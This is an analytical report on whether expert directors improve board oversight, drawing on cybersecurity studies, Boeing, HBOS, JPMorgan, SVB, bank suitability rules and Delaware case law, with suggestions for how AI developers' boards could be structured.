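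Fewer reported weaknesses, fewer restatements and faster reporting together fit better with systems that worked better, because an expert who only made a company look harder for flaws would probably increase the number of weaknesses it reported. But auditors can check an accounting system's output against a correct answer, which is rarely possible with an AI model, and accounting errors are a different kind of failure from a hacking attack.

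### Why a new committee may go with more breaches

Some boards have a technology committee, which oversees IT and often its security. Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2016) found in *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* that companies with such a committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year. The link came mainly from recently formed committees and from attacks by outsiders. Companies with older committees were less likely to report a breach.

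One explanation is that a new committee brings to light breaches that the company would otherwise have missed or kept quiet. Suppose 1,000 companies without a committee suffer 40 breaches a year, and detect and disclose half of them, or 20. Another 1,000 companies have committees that prevent a quarter of the breaches, leaving 30, but they detect and disclose 80% of those, or 24. The companies with committees would then disclose more breaches even though they suffered fewer.

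| | Breaches | Share disclosed | Breaches disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a committee | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| With a committee | 30 | 80% | 24 |

The companies with committees are safer, but a researcher who sees only disclosed breaches would conclude the opposite. A new committee might also order the company's first thorough search of its systems and find intrusions that began years earlier. Reported breaches would fall once the company had dealt with those older intrusions.

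Bai's *The Role of Audit Committee Cyber Risk Oversight in Data Breach Disclosure* supports part of this explanation. Among companies that had suffered a breach, those whose audit committee oversaw cyber risk were more likely to disclose the breach in their official filings, and did so sooner. These disclosures are useful to investors and customers, but they are not evidence that the oversight prevents breaches.

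The other explanation is that companies set up committees because hackers have just attacked them or because they expect an attack. This also fits the pattern Higgs and colleagues found, since the danger may pass as the committee ages.

### Expertise hired after a failure

Frank, in *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, studied 70,606 annual observations of companies from 2004 to 2021, including 1,080 confirmed breaches. In simple comparisons, breaches were associated with most of the safeguards she tested, including technology committees and directors with backgrounds in technology, cybersecurity, consulting or the largest accounting firms. She thinks companies were adding these safeguards in response to breaches. When she adjusted for each company's lasting characteristics, companies with a cybersecurity committee were less likely to suffer a breach. The study is better evidence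 that cybersecurity committees prevent breaches than that directors with relevant backgrounds do.

Michel Benaroch and Anna Chernobai examined 110 operational IT failures at listed US financial companies. They tracked whether, after a failure, independent directors had more IT experience, executive directors had more IT experience, a chief information officer left the board, or the company created an IT committee. Companies added IT competence after a failure, and they added more when their share price had fallen further. The improvement was confined to the executives on the board. Executive directors had more IT experience, and chief information officers with board seats left more often. Independent directors, whose job is to check the executives, did not gain IT experience in the same way.

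In Syracuse University's *Novel Research Demonstrates Improvements in Board Level IT Governance*, Benaroch says that companies making significant board changes tend to recover faster because they can show investors that they are committed to preventing another crisis. This recovery concerns investors' trust, which a well-publicised appointment could restore even if the company's systems were as fragile as before.

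Investors may also punish a company more for a failure when they expected its board to prevent it. *No Rose without a thorn* (2021) studied 107 operational IT failures at listed US companies and found that share prices did worse afterwards when the board had more IT competence. Its explanation is that investors had already paid more for the shares because they expected better oversight. By contrast, Higgs and colleagues found that share prices fell less after attacks by outsiders when the board had a technology committee. Neither result shows how many failures the boards prevented.

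### Do directors with IT degrees stop attacks?

Measuring directors' expertise before a breach is one way to establish the order of events. An anonymous working paper, *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, does this for 3,811 listed US companies from 2010 to 2021, using directors' expertise up to three years earlier. It counts any director with an IT-related degree as an expert. Companies with more of these directors did not have significantly fewer total breaches or malware attacks, but they did have fewer attacks involving phishing, wrongly configured systems and unauthorised access. The paper attributes this to IT-educated directors improving staff training and awareness more than technical defences.

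This result rests on very small numbers. On average, 0.1% of a company's directors had an IT degree. If a typical board has nine members and an expert board has one expert, about 1% of the paper's 22,106 annual observations, or roughly 200, had an expert at all. Companies in the sample suffered phishing attacks in 0.3% of years, so 200 observations would normally include fewer than one attack, and finding none would be unremarkable. The paper's breakdown by industry implies that experts were somewhat more common than 0.1%, but even 600 observations with an expert would include only about two phishing attacks on average.

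The paper also uses an instrument that combines state laws requiring companies to disclose breaches with the number of IT-educated directors in each state. Those laws could change the number of disclosed breaches, the outcome the paper measures, regardless of who sits on companies' boards. The instrument may therefore not isolate the effect of directors. The paper does not establish that technical directors prevent attacks, and because it measures expertise by education, it would miss a director who studied history but had run a security department.

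### What expert directors do in the boardroom

Interviews can show more about how expertise works than counts of rare events can. For *Inexpert Supervision*, Lowry, Vance and Vance interviewed 20 directors (five of whom had worked in cybersecurity management), 11 executives responsible for security and seven consultants who advise boards.

Directors with and without expertise did much the same things. They received reports from the chief information security officer, the executive who runs the company's cyber defences, and asked questions. But many interviewees said that directors without expertise asked superficial questions, or asked whether an attack in the news could happen to them. Some boards depended on the security chief to teach them the subject, set the targets, and decide what they should see. One security chief gave the board a list of questions to ask.

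In one case, a director who worked as a chief information officer asked for an independent review of a company's security. When the board asked what the director was worried about, the director replied that there was no way to know without a review. The company's security chief, interviewed separately, said that without the director's request, the company would have had neither the review nor the system for measuring progress that resulted from it. At another company, a director without expertise met the technology executives regularly to study security in depth. The chief information officer described the meetings as three to four hours of training.

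Eight of the 13 non-expert directors who discussed expertise said it made no substantial difference to the questions directors asked, while all five experts and 12 of 13 executives and consultants said it did. The non-expert directors were also less worried that security chiefs might soften their reports. Lowry and colleagues asked another 33 security chiefs about this, and their median estimate was that 40% of their peers filtered reports to make themselves or their superiors look better.

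Experts have a reason to say that expertise matters. The study recruited interviewees partly through one another and did not measure whether companies with expert directors suffered fewer breaches. Its best evidence is the account of the independent review, because the executive who had to do the extra work agreed that it was needed. The setting is closer to AI safety than auditing is, since the risks change quickly, few directors understand them, and the people being overseen help decide what good oversight looks like.

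### The SEC's cybersecurity proposal

In March 2022 the SEC proposed that listed companies name any directors with cybersecurity expertise and describe that expertise. The proposal didn't define expertise, but suggested that companies consider work experience, degrees, certificates and other knowledge. It was less strict than the rule on audit committee financial experts, because a company without a cybersecurity expert would not have had to explain why. It also included a legal safe harbour for the directors named.

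Supporters argued that investors needed the information to judge whether a board could oversee a serious risk. The interviews partly support this argument, since a company can truthfully report that its board reviews cybersecurity every quarter even if the directors understand little of what they hear.

Opponents replied that boards already oversee many technical matters without a specialist in each. They also warned that the disclosure would push companies to hire from a small pool of qualified people, which would be hardest for smaller companies, and might displace directors with broader experience. Hester Peirce, a commissioner who voted against the proposal, objected that its disclosure requirements would in practice dictate how companies run their boards. The history of the financial expert rule gives her objection some support, because few companies wanted to admit that they had no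 expert.

The SEC dropped its proposed requirement that companies disclose directors' cybersecurity expertise from its final rule in July 2023. It accepted that managers do most cybersecurity work, and that directors with broad skills in risk and strategy can often oversee them without specialist knowledge. Companies must still describe how the board oversees cybersecurity risk and what expertise the responsible managers have.

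Proudfoot and Madnick (2026) similarly recommend in the Harvard Business Review that boards concentrate on choosing and overseeing strong security executives instead of becoming technical experts. But a board has to be able to recognise a strong security executive. Lowry and colleagues argue that expert directors are better at judging whether the security chief is right for the job, and that a board relying on the chief for its education is less likely to replace them.

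Large companies have moved towards disclosure without the rule. EY (2024) found that 71% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, mentioned cybersecurity in at least one director's biography, up from 34% in 2018. Among 1,000 companies that Lowry and colleagues chose at random from a much wider index, fewer than 15% disclosed a director with cybersecurity expertise. The higher Fortune 100 figure may partly reflect better-known companies recruiting better-qualified directors, but a mention in a biography is also weak evidence of expertise. In 2023, New York's financial regulator required the boards of companies it supervises to understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, but did not require them to include a specialist.

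### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, flight-control software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Shareholders sued the directors, and in September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed their main claim to proceed (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). At that stage the court had to accept the shareholders' well-supported allegations as true, and the case settled before a trial could test them.

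Boeing's board included people who knew about aircraft. Its chairman and chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, was an aerospace engineer who had spent his career at the company. David Calhoun had run General Electric's aircraft engine business, and Lawrence Kellner had run Continental Airlines. Other directors came from industries such as insurance, medicine and energy, or from government. But none of the directors had made a career in aircraft safety, which involves specialising in how aircraft fail rather than in how to build or operate them.

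The court focused mainly on what information reached the directors. According to the allegations it accepted, no board committee was directly responsible for airplane safety, and the board did not regularly discuss it. The audit committee oversaw risk but concentrated on financial matters. Managers had no standing duty to report to the board on safety, so directors received occasional reports of mostly favourable or strategic information. Managers had seen warning signs about the aircraft that never reached the board.

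The first crash did not quickly change this. The board held its first call about the crash more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 the directors decided to delay any investigation of their own while regulators carried out theirs. The second crash happened the following month. Kellner or Calhoun could have asked how many sensors the software relied on, and would have understood the answer. The board's routine gave them no occasion to ask, though their experience might have led them to demand one.

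Boeing then changed its reporting and its board. In April 2019 the directors formed a temporary committee to review how the company designed and built aircraft, and in August they created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee. They added safety-related experience to the criteria for choosing directors, backed a new safety organisation within the company, and had engineers report to the chief engineer instead of the heads of their business units. In 2021 the new directors included David Joyce, another former head of General Electric's aviation business, and Stayce Harris, a retired Air Force general who had also been an airline pilot. The later settlement added requirements for directors with relevant experience.

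In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had refitted it without the bolts meant to hold it in place. Nobody died. The next month, an expert panel that Congress had required after the crashes reported a disconnect between senior management and other employees over safety. The accident shows that basic manufacturing errors can still happen under a board with a safety committee and aviation expertise. It can't show that the new directors achieved nothing, since nobody knows how many other accidents they helped prevent.

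Boeing's case is relevant to AI developers because it shows the difference between having technical skill and receiving safety information. A machine-learning scientist on a developer's board would be in Kellner's position if the board received no regular safety reports and had no way to hear from the staff who run the tests.

### AI-literate boards

Advocates of AI expertise on boards most often cite a figure from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Axios, the researchers found that companies whose directors understood AI had a return on equity (a year's profit divided by the shareholders' stake) 10.9 percentage points higher than their peers.

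Return on equity does not measure risk, and taking more risk can raise it. Suppose a company has assets of 100 and earns 10 a year. If shareholders provide all the money, the return on equity is 10%. If they provide 30 and the company borrows the other 70 at 5%, it pays 3.5 in interest and keeps a profit of 6.5, a return of 21.7%. That is an increase of more than 10.9 points, though the company makes the same things in the same way. The company is also riskier, because a loss of 30 would now wipe out the shareholders.

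Cutting safety spending also raises return on equity, because the savings appear immediately, while an accident may happen years later or never. In the US bank study by Minton and colleagues, institutions with more financial experts had better share-price returns in 2006 but worse ones in 2007 and 2008, so a study that ended in 2006 would have made expert directors look beneficial.

The gap also does not show that AI-literate directors improved profits, because successful technology companies are more likely both to earn high returns and to attract directors who understand AI. Tufford and colleagues found at least one AI expert on 53% of the boards of information technology companies in their MSCI study, about twice the share across all industries. Comparing companies within the same industry would remove some of this difference, but the most profitable companies in an industry may still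 recruit the most sought-after directors.

Tufford and colleagues found that 25% of boards had an AI expert by mid-2025, but only 14% had what they call integrated expertise. To count, an expert also had to be independent, own at least $150,000 of the company's shares or be subject to a share-ownership policy, sit on fewer than four boards, and hold a leadership role or a seat on a main committee. The last requirement was the one experts most often did not meet. In communication services, 41% of boards had an expert but only 11% had an integrated one.

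The idea behind the tests is reasonable, as Tufford and colleagues cite research that found less misconduct at companies whose lead independent director met a similar combination of tests. But they did not check whether boards with integrated AI experts had fewer failures, so the 14% figure measures how boards are arranged, not how well they oversee AI. Investors who discussed the results in April 2026 pointed out that European companies less often pay directors in shares, and that a director can hold a committee seat without influencing the committee.

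Two of the tests suit investors better than they suit people worried about AI accidents. The share-ownership test is meant to align directors with the company's long-term financial success, but that may not protect outsiders whose losses the company would never have to cover. The committee test counts committees for audit, pay, governance, nominations and risk. A safety researcher on an AI developer's board would fail both tests if she declined to own its shares and served only on a technical committee with no formal responsibility for risk, even if she were the only director who could tell that a safety report was wrong.

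## How do bank supervisors judge whether a board knows enough?

In many countries, a bank supervisor can block a director's appointment. Supervisors also judge whether the board as a whole has the knowledge it needs, a test they call collective suitability. Much of the case for these checks comes from HBOS, JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank, where critics blamed large losses partly on directors who lacked relevant experience.

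### HBOS

The mortgage lender Halifax and the Bank of Scotland merged in 2001 to form HBOS. In October 2008 HBOS was nearly unable to pay its debts and turned to the Bank of England for emergency loans. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which have since taken over supervising UK banks, held the board ultimately responsible in their inquiry report, *The failure of HBOS plc (HBOS)* (2015).

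Only one of the twelve non-executive directors who served at HBOS in the years before it failed had a background in banking, and he joined in May 2007. All twelve had succeeded in their own fields and had long experience of corporate boards, but the regulators concluded that their lack of banking knowledge made it hard for them to challenge managers. The regulators found little record of board debate about the bank's heavy borrowing from financial markets, or about its corporate lending division's claim to have unique expertise in commercial property.

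Both chief executives in this period also had limited banking experience. Only the heads of the corporate and international divisions had worked in corporate banking, so the board relied on them to oversee their own lending. From 2008 to 2011, their divisions accounted for £37.4 billion of the group's £52.6 billion in losses on loans and securities.

HBOS treated risk management in much the same way. The FCA and PRA found that three people ran the group's risk department between 2005 and 2008, none for longer than 18 months. Two had no earlier experience in risk, and the third had little in credit risk, the danger that borrowers will not repay. The board's monthly information pack came from the investor relations team, whose usual job is to present the company to shareholders. The pack showed important messages in red, but often so much text was red that readers couldn't tell what mattered.

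In 2006 a credit committee asked for the group's total exposure to property, and several parts of the business couldn't supply it. More bankers on the board would not have solved this problem by themselves, because a director with a career in lending would have got no better answer. But such a director would have been more likely to see the missing figure as a reason to stop lending.

Lord Stevenson, the former HBOS chairman, and other former non-executives rejected some of the inquiry's conclusions. They argued that it played down a financial crisis that nobody could have foreseen (City AM, *Former HBOS non-executive directors including then-chairman Lord Stevenson and Sir Charles Dunstone*). They had a point, since most stockbrokers' reports still recommended buying HBOS shares throughout 2007, and its capital ratios were in line with those of its rivals until late that year. But a parliamentary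 commission estimated that losses in three divisions would have made HBOS insolvent whatever happened to its funding (UK Parliament, *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"*, 2013). The board had also heard concerns in 2005 about appointing a non-specialist to run the risk department.

A stronger reason for caution is that the FCA and PRA describe the board's composition as typical for a large UK bank at the time. If other banks with similar boards survived, the directors' inexperience can't fully explain the failure. The inquiry examined one bank in detail and did not compare it with banks that had similar directors but lent more carefully.

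### JPMorgan's London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The press called the trader responsible the London Whale because his positions were so large. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), based on more than 50 interviews, is best known for its findings about managers, not about directors' experience. In February 2012 one risk measure projected that the bank could lose $6.3 billion, but a key risk manager dismissed it as "garbage", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors* (2013).

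Critics outside the inquiry focused on the board. The National Association of Corporate Directors' *Trending Oversight Topics* recalls the complaint that no member of JPMorgan's risk committee had direct experience of risk management. A director with that experience would have known to ask why the bank's own measures disagreed so much. But a warning that managers dismissed might never have reached the committee, so this case is weaker evidence for expert directors than HBOS is.

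### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served mainly technology and life sciences companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and invested much of its new deposits in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and California's banking regulator closed the bank the next day.

In the *Executive Summary* (2023) of the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, staff blamed the bank's board and managers first, then the Federal Reserve's own supervision. They found that managers had not given the board adequate information about risks. The updates the board received did not properly highlight the bank's shortage of ready cash until November 2022, although conditions had been getting worse for months. In the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (2023), they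 added that the board did not have enough experience for a bank with over $200 billion in assets.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and the California regulator wrote to Silicon Valley Bank's directors in May 2022, nine months before the bank collapsed. They said the board lacked members with experience of managing risk at a large financial institution, and that this had hindered its oversight. The risk committee had never met the chief risk officer without other managers present, and it relied heavily on the chief executive's opinion of the officer's work. The supervisors gave the board until 31 August to produce a plan that included new criteria for recruiting directors and a training programme.

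According to *SVB and Lehman Brothers*, by the governance consultancy Sodali, the financial experience on SVB's board was in investment banking, and apparently none of the twelve directors had worked in commercial banking, which was most of SVB's business. Many researchers would still have counted the investment bankers as financial experts.

Unlike the letter, the review was written with hindsight about the collapse, as the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges. The review was also written in only about six weeks. In August 2022 supervisors agreed that SVB's safety did not appear to be under threat, because they had not yet recognised the growing danger from interest rates and withdrawals. They had noticed that the board was inexperienced but did not foresee what it would miss.

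SVB's directors may have known enough to oversee the smaller bank they had joined. An AI developer can also outgrow its board's knowledge, because a new model may have dangerous abilities that earlier ones lacked. A developer could reassess that knowledge at yearly reviews and whenever a model reaches a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards).

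### How European supervisors assess a director

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and national authorities handle most of the others. The ECB revised the guide to its approach in 2021, and Linklaters' *Fit and proper* says the aim was to describe in more detail what the ECB expects of board members. A bank first assesses its own candidate, then sends the supervisor a questionnaire and a CV. The supervisor may also interview the candidate.

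They then apply five tests:

1. **Experience.** The ECB presumes that an ordinary non-executive has enough after three years of recent, relevant work in senior management, with some theoretical knowledge of banking. It expects ten years from a chief executive. A bank can still propose someone who falls short if it gives a good reason, such as specialist knowledge that the board needs.
2. **Reputation.** Supervisors look for criminal convictions, regulatory penalties and unresolved investigations.
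3. **Conflicts of interest and independence of mind.** They ask about loans from the bank, business ties and personal relationships, and whether the candidate can resist pressure from colleagues.
4. **Time.** EU law limits directors of significant banks to one executive and two non-executive posts, or four non-executive posts, with some exceptions.
5. **Collective suitability.** The bank has to show that its board, with the new member, understands the bank's activities and main risks.

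The supervisor can approve the candidate, refuse, or approve with conditions, such as taking a course or giving up another directorship.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issue joint guidelines on assessing whether boards know enough, which cover banks and investment firms across the EU. An annex includes a matrix that a bank can use to rate each director's knowledge of each subject. The bank fills in the matrix itself, as US companies do with the skills matrices they publish for shareholders, but it goes to a supervisor who can question the ratings.

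The EBA (2026) and ESMA consulted on revised guidelines from 25 February to 25 May 2026, to bring them into line with changes to EU banking law. Spain's securities regulator, CNMV, explains in *Consultation paper on the review of the Joint ESMA and EBA Guidelines* that some countries assess directors only after they have started work. Large banks in those countries would have to apply before a director starts. Supervisors would also have to assess finance chiefs and the heads of control functions such as risk management. The law firm Simmons & Simmons notes in *ESMA and the EBA consult on draft suitability Guidelines under CRD6* (2026) that the draft puts more weight on digital risks, including AI. This part of the draft would concern banks that use AI, so knowing how a lending model can go wrong would matter more than knowing how a frontier system might.

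Article 5 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires directors of financial companies to keep their knowledge of information and communication technology (ICT) risk up to date, partly through regular training. They must know enough to understand and assess that risk and its effect on the company's operations. The duty falls on every director, so a company can't meet it by recruiting one specialist to the board.

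### The UK and Australia

In the UK, the FCA and PRA must approve people before they take up the most senior roles at a bank, including chair of the board and chairs of its main committees. Other non-executives do not need approval, but the bank must check that they are fit for the role.

The government and regulators are now making this process lighter. When a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, a company can appoint temporary cover and now has up to 12 weeks to submit an application for the role (FCA, 2026). Most of the first set of changes took effect on 24 April 2026 (FCA, *PS26/6*, 2026). HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) also proposes shorter deadlines for the regulators' decisions, and the government wants far fewer roles to need advance approval. Linklaters expects the regulators to consult on the next phase later in 2026 if the government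 changes the law (*UK streamlines senior manager accountability processes*).

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. According to Bright Law's *APRA governance standards review*, APRA saw weaknesses in directors' skills, narrow checks on whether people were fit for their posts, and directors who stayed on boards too long. In March 2025 it proposed a default limit of 10 years for non-executive directors and discussing planned appointments early with some companies. It raised the proposed limit to 12 years after industry objected, according to its *Governance review update*. Its revised draft of June 2026 would strengthen the requirements on directors' fitness but end routine paperwork for 6,000 people. The consultation (APRA 2026) closed on 28 August.

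The rules stood as follows in October 2026.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ECB guide | Directors of the euro area's largest banks | Revised in 2021 |
| EBA and ESMA guidelines | Directors of banks and investment firms across the EU | Existing version in force; consultation on a new one closed in May |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act, Article 5 | Directors of most EU financial companies | In force since January 2025 |
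| UK approval regime | Senior managers, including chairs of boards and main committees | First changes in force since April; further changes need legislation |
| APRA's draft governance standard | Directors and executives of Australian banks, insurers and pension funds | Final version planned for late 2026, to take effect in early 2028 |

### How an average can hide a gap

A bank could rate each director from 1 to 4 on each subject. In this invented example, 1 means little knowledge, 2 means the director can follow a report, 3 means she can challenge it, and 4 means she is a specialist.

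| | Former finance chief | Former lender | Former regulator | Retail executive | Former technology chief | Average | Directors scoring 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Funding | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Accounts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 | 4 |
| Regulation | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.4 | 2 |
| ICT risk | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 1 |

The board's overall average is 2.68, and its averages for ICT risk and regulation are the same. But two directors can challenge a report on regulation, while only one, the former technology chief, can challenge a report on ICT risk.

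Suppose a bank is deciding whether to move its records to a cloud company in which the board's technology expert owns shares. She has a conflict of interest and must leave the room, which leaves the decision to four people who can follow the managers' report but not challenge it. Such conflicts may be common, because people who know a technical field well have usually worked for its suppliers or invested in them.

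If she resigns, the average for ICT risk falls only from 2.4 to 2.0. The board's overall average rises from 2.68 to 2.8, because she scored low on everything else. A supervisor who looked only at the overall average would think the board had improved, even though it had lost its only expert on ICT risk.

The bank can find the gap by counting the directors who score at least 3 on each subject. It can then remove each director from the table in turn and check whether every subject still has someone who can challenge managers on it. If each expert is absent or conflicted for one decision in ten, a board with a single expert has nobody to challenge managers on 10% of decisions. With two experts, this falls to 1%, provided that their absences and conflicts are unrelated. Two experts who had both invested in the same supplier, for example, would both have to leave the room for decisions about it.

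An AI developer could use the same method, but it would have to choose the matrix's subjects carefully. If the matrix had one row for "AI", a director who had built powerful models would score 4 even without knowing how to test them for safety. Separate rows for building models, testing for dangerous abilities, and security would show whether the board depended on one person for any of them.

### Do the tests work?

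A supervisor's refusal rate is a poor measure of whether its test works. Suppose banks want to appoint 100 people, 20 of whom know too little. Expecting close scrutiny, the banks drop 15 of the 20 before applying and withdraw three more after difficult interviews. The supervisor refuses one and wrongly approves the last. It refuses only one of 85 applicants, or 1.2%, although the test keeps out 19 of the 20. A supervisor who approved almost everyone without checking them could have the same refusal rate.

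Withdrawals and conditions are more informative because they show where supervisors had doubts. But a rise in either could mean that candidates got worse or that supervisors asked harder questions. To learn whether the tests make banks safer, researchers would need to follow similar banks through a crisis and compare those whose supervisors applied the tests strictly with those whose supervisors were more lenient.

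Hau, Radach and Thum's results suggest that new legislation in Germany barely changed what bank board members knew. If so, it can't have made banks much safer by making their boards more knowledgeable. Supervisors may have set the standard too low, since politicians counted as financial experts under their guidance.

Supervisors can be reluctant to downgrade a successful bank, as they were with SVB. They rated its management as satisfactory from 2017 to 2021, although they had been pointing out weaknesses in its risk management since 2018. The Federal Reserve found that strong profits had reassured them. A larger and more experienced team took over in 2021, but it hesitated to lower a rating that the previous team had only recently confirmed. It lowered the rating in August 2022, but an agreement to fix the problems was still unfinished after more than seven months of work when SVB failed.

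The supervisors' intervention had some effect. SVB's chief risk officer left in April 2022, and the bank hired risk staff with experience of large banks. But in August many of the new staff were still working out what was wrong, and SVB didn't fill the chief risk officer's post until December. The bank gained this expertise too late to change its investments.

Approval is also weak evidence of a director's later performance unless supervisors reassess the director. After HBOS failed, Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the parliamentary commission, said the regulator appeared not to have checked whether HBOS's former leaders were still fit for approved posts elsewhere in finance, according to Financial Planning Today's *HBOS failure board was a model of self delusion*.

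### Box-ticking, uniform boards and outsiders

Critics say that the tests encourage companies to produce paperwork instead of better oversight. SVB partly supports this complaint, since the Federal Reserve found that its board often treated supervisors' findings as a compliance exercise. But some paperwork is useful, because a bank that can't show a supervisor the results of an evaluation may not have done one. HBOS's annual reports said that it had evaluated its board, but the inquiry saw no evidence of evaluations for 2005, 2006 or 2007, as Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2015) notes.

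Industry groups have objected to rigid rules in particular. In its submission, the Australian Institute of Company Directors still calls parts of APRA's revised draft "unnecessarily prescriptive". InvestorDaily's *Super bodies caution APRA against rigid proposals on board composition* reports that pension fund bodies warned the original proposals could weaken governance. These groups represent the people and companies the rules would constrain, so they have an interest in lighter rules. Their objection to a fixed limit on how long directors can serve is still reasonable, because a board could lose the only director who remembers the last crisis.

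The tests could also make boards more alike. If supervisors measure experience mainly in years of banking, banks will nominate career bankers, who may share blind spots, as Almandoz and Tilcsik warned after studying US community banks. HBOS had the opposite problem, with one banker among its twelve non-executives, but nothing in the inquiry suggests that filling all twelve seats with bankers would have been better.

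Under collective suitability, one director can cover what another lacks, so a bank can appoint a security engineer who has never worked in finance if other directors understand lending. She could still fail the individual tests if she has never held a senior management post and the supervisor applies the experience threshold strictly. Many AI safety researchers would face the same obstacle under rules copied from banking. A better rule for AI developers would set a lower minimum for each director, covering a board member's duties and the basics of the technology. It would set a higher minimum for the board as a whole, including at least two people able to challenge managers on safety. Someone outside the company would also have to check the ratings, which bank supervisors can do but no one has the power to do for most AI developers.

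## Are expert directors held to a higher legal standard?

Bank supervisors assess most directors before anything has gone wrong, whereas courts assess them afterwards, when shareholders or a regulator sue. A candidate with rare skills may fear that a judge will expect more of her than of her colleagues. UK and German law do expect more of a director with relevant expertise. Delaware law, which applies to the many large US companies incorporated there, formally does not, but a judge can still treat what an expert knew as evidence against her.

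### Care, loyalty and oversight

Directors owe their company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and think before they decide. Delaware judges seldom find a breach because they apply the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors acted honestly, on an informed basis and in the company's interest. To overcome this presumption, shareholders have to show something like gross negligence in how the board reached its decision, not just a bad result.

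Directors also owe a duty of loyalty, which Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* describes as acting in good faith and in the reasonable belief that one's actions are best for the company and its residual claimants, normally the shareholders. Directors breach this duty when they put their own interests first or knowingly neglect their job.

Directors of a Delaware company may owe no money damages for carelessness, because Section 102(b)(7) of the state's corporation law lets a company rule them out in its charter, the document that creates the company. The charter can't rule out damages for disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law or improper personal gain.

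Shareholders who think a board failed to watch for danger can bring an oversight claim, often called a Caremark claim after a 1996 case. They must show that the directors either utterly failed to set up any system for reporting problems to the board, or set one up and then consciously ignored it. Either way, the directors must have known they were failing in their duties. This makes it a loyalty claim, which a charter clause does not block. But the judge in the 1996 case called it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

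Expert directors have more reason than most to worry about the distinction between carelessness and bad faith, because an expert who recognises a warning and does nothing may have acted in bad faith, while a generalist who misses it has been careless at worst.

### The analyst who voted yes

Expert directors worry most about *In re Emerging Communications, Inc. Shareholders Litigation* (Jacobs, 2004). Emerging Communications owned the US Virgin Islands' telephone company. In 1998 its chairman and controlling shareholder, Jeffrey Prosser, bought out the other shareholders at $10.25 a share. Justice Jacobs later valued the shares at $38.05. Prosser had withheld the company's latest financial projections from the directors who negotiated the price, so most of the board had no reason to know how unfair it was.

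Salvatore Muoio did have reason to know the price was unfair, because he had worked for more than a decade as a securities analyst, much of it covering telecommunications. He conceded that $10.25 was at the low end of fair value, and he had told the chairman of the negotiating committee that the committee might get as much as $20. He then voted for the deal without objecting. The other outside directors could plausibly say they had relied on an investment bank's opinion that the price was fair. Jacobs rejected that excuse for Muoio, who knew the industry at least as well as the bank did.

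Jacobs held Muoio liable, "albeit with reluctance", together with Prosser, Prosser's lawyer and two of Prosser's companies. Four directors who had voted the same way as Muoio owed nothing. The five liable defendants owed the shareholders $27.80 a share, the difference between the price and the fair value. The share counts in the judgment imply a total of around $125 million before interest, and the shareholders could pursue any one of the five for all of it.

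The case against Muoio rested on a conflict of interest as well as his expertise. One of Prosser's companies paid him a retainer of $200,000 a year, and he had sought up to $2 million for advising on another deal. Jacobs concluded that Muoio had either protected his business with Prosser or consciously ignored his duty to the other shareholders. The conflict alone does not explain the outcome, since two of the directors who escaped liability also depended on Prosser. One of them, John Vondras, was an engineer with over 25 years in telecommunications, but knowing how a telephone network runs had not enabled him to value the shares.

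Muoio also faced an unusually difficult test. Because Prosser controlled both the buyer and the company being sold, the directors had to prove that the deal was fair, and then that any failure on their part was only careless. Muoio couldn't prove that his was. In most lawsuits, the shareholders would have had to prove that he acted in bad faith.

### Citigroup's financial experts

Five years later, shareholders tried to use directors' expertise in an oversight claim over Citigroup's losses on about $55 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. In *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (Chandler, 2009), they argued that the directors should have heeded the warnings because most of them sat on the audit and risk management committee and counted as audit committee financial experts.

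Chandler dismissed the oversight claims without a trial. The warnings were largely public news, such as a 2005 newspaper column about a housing bubble and the bankruptcies of other lenders. The committee had met eleven times in 2006 and twelve times in 2007, and the shareholders had not explained what was wrong with the way it monitored risk. Chandler also pointed out that bad luck as well as bad judgement can cause a huge loss, and that a judge looking back can hardly tell which it was. Researchers who study bank directors and crisis losses also have difficulty telling the two apart.

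In a footnote, Chandler wrote that special expertise does not by itself raise the standard of care in oversight cases. He added, citing the Emerging Communications decision, that what a director knows and understands is relevant to whether she acted in bad faith. The two rulings are therefore consistent. Every director faces the same test, but it is easier to prove that an expert understood the danger she ignored. One awkward result is that a Delaware director can be legally safer if she never understands the problem.

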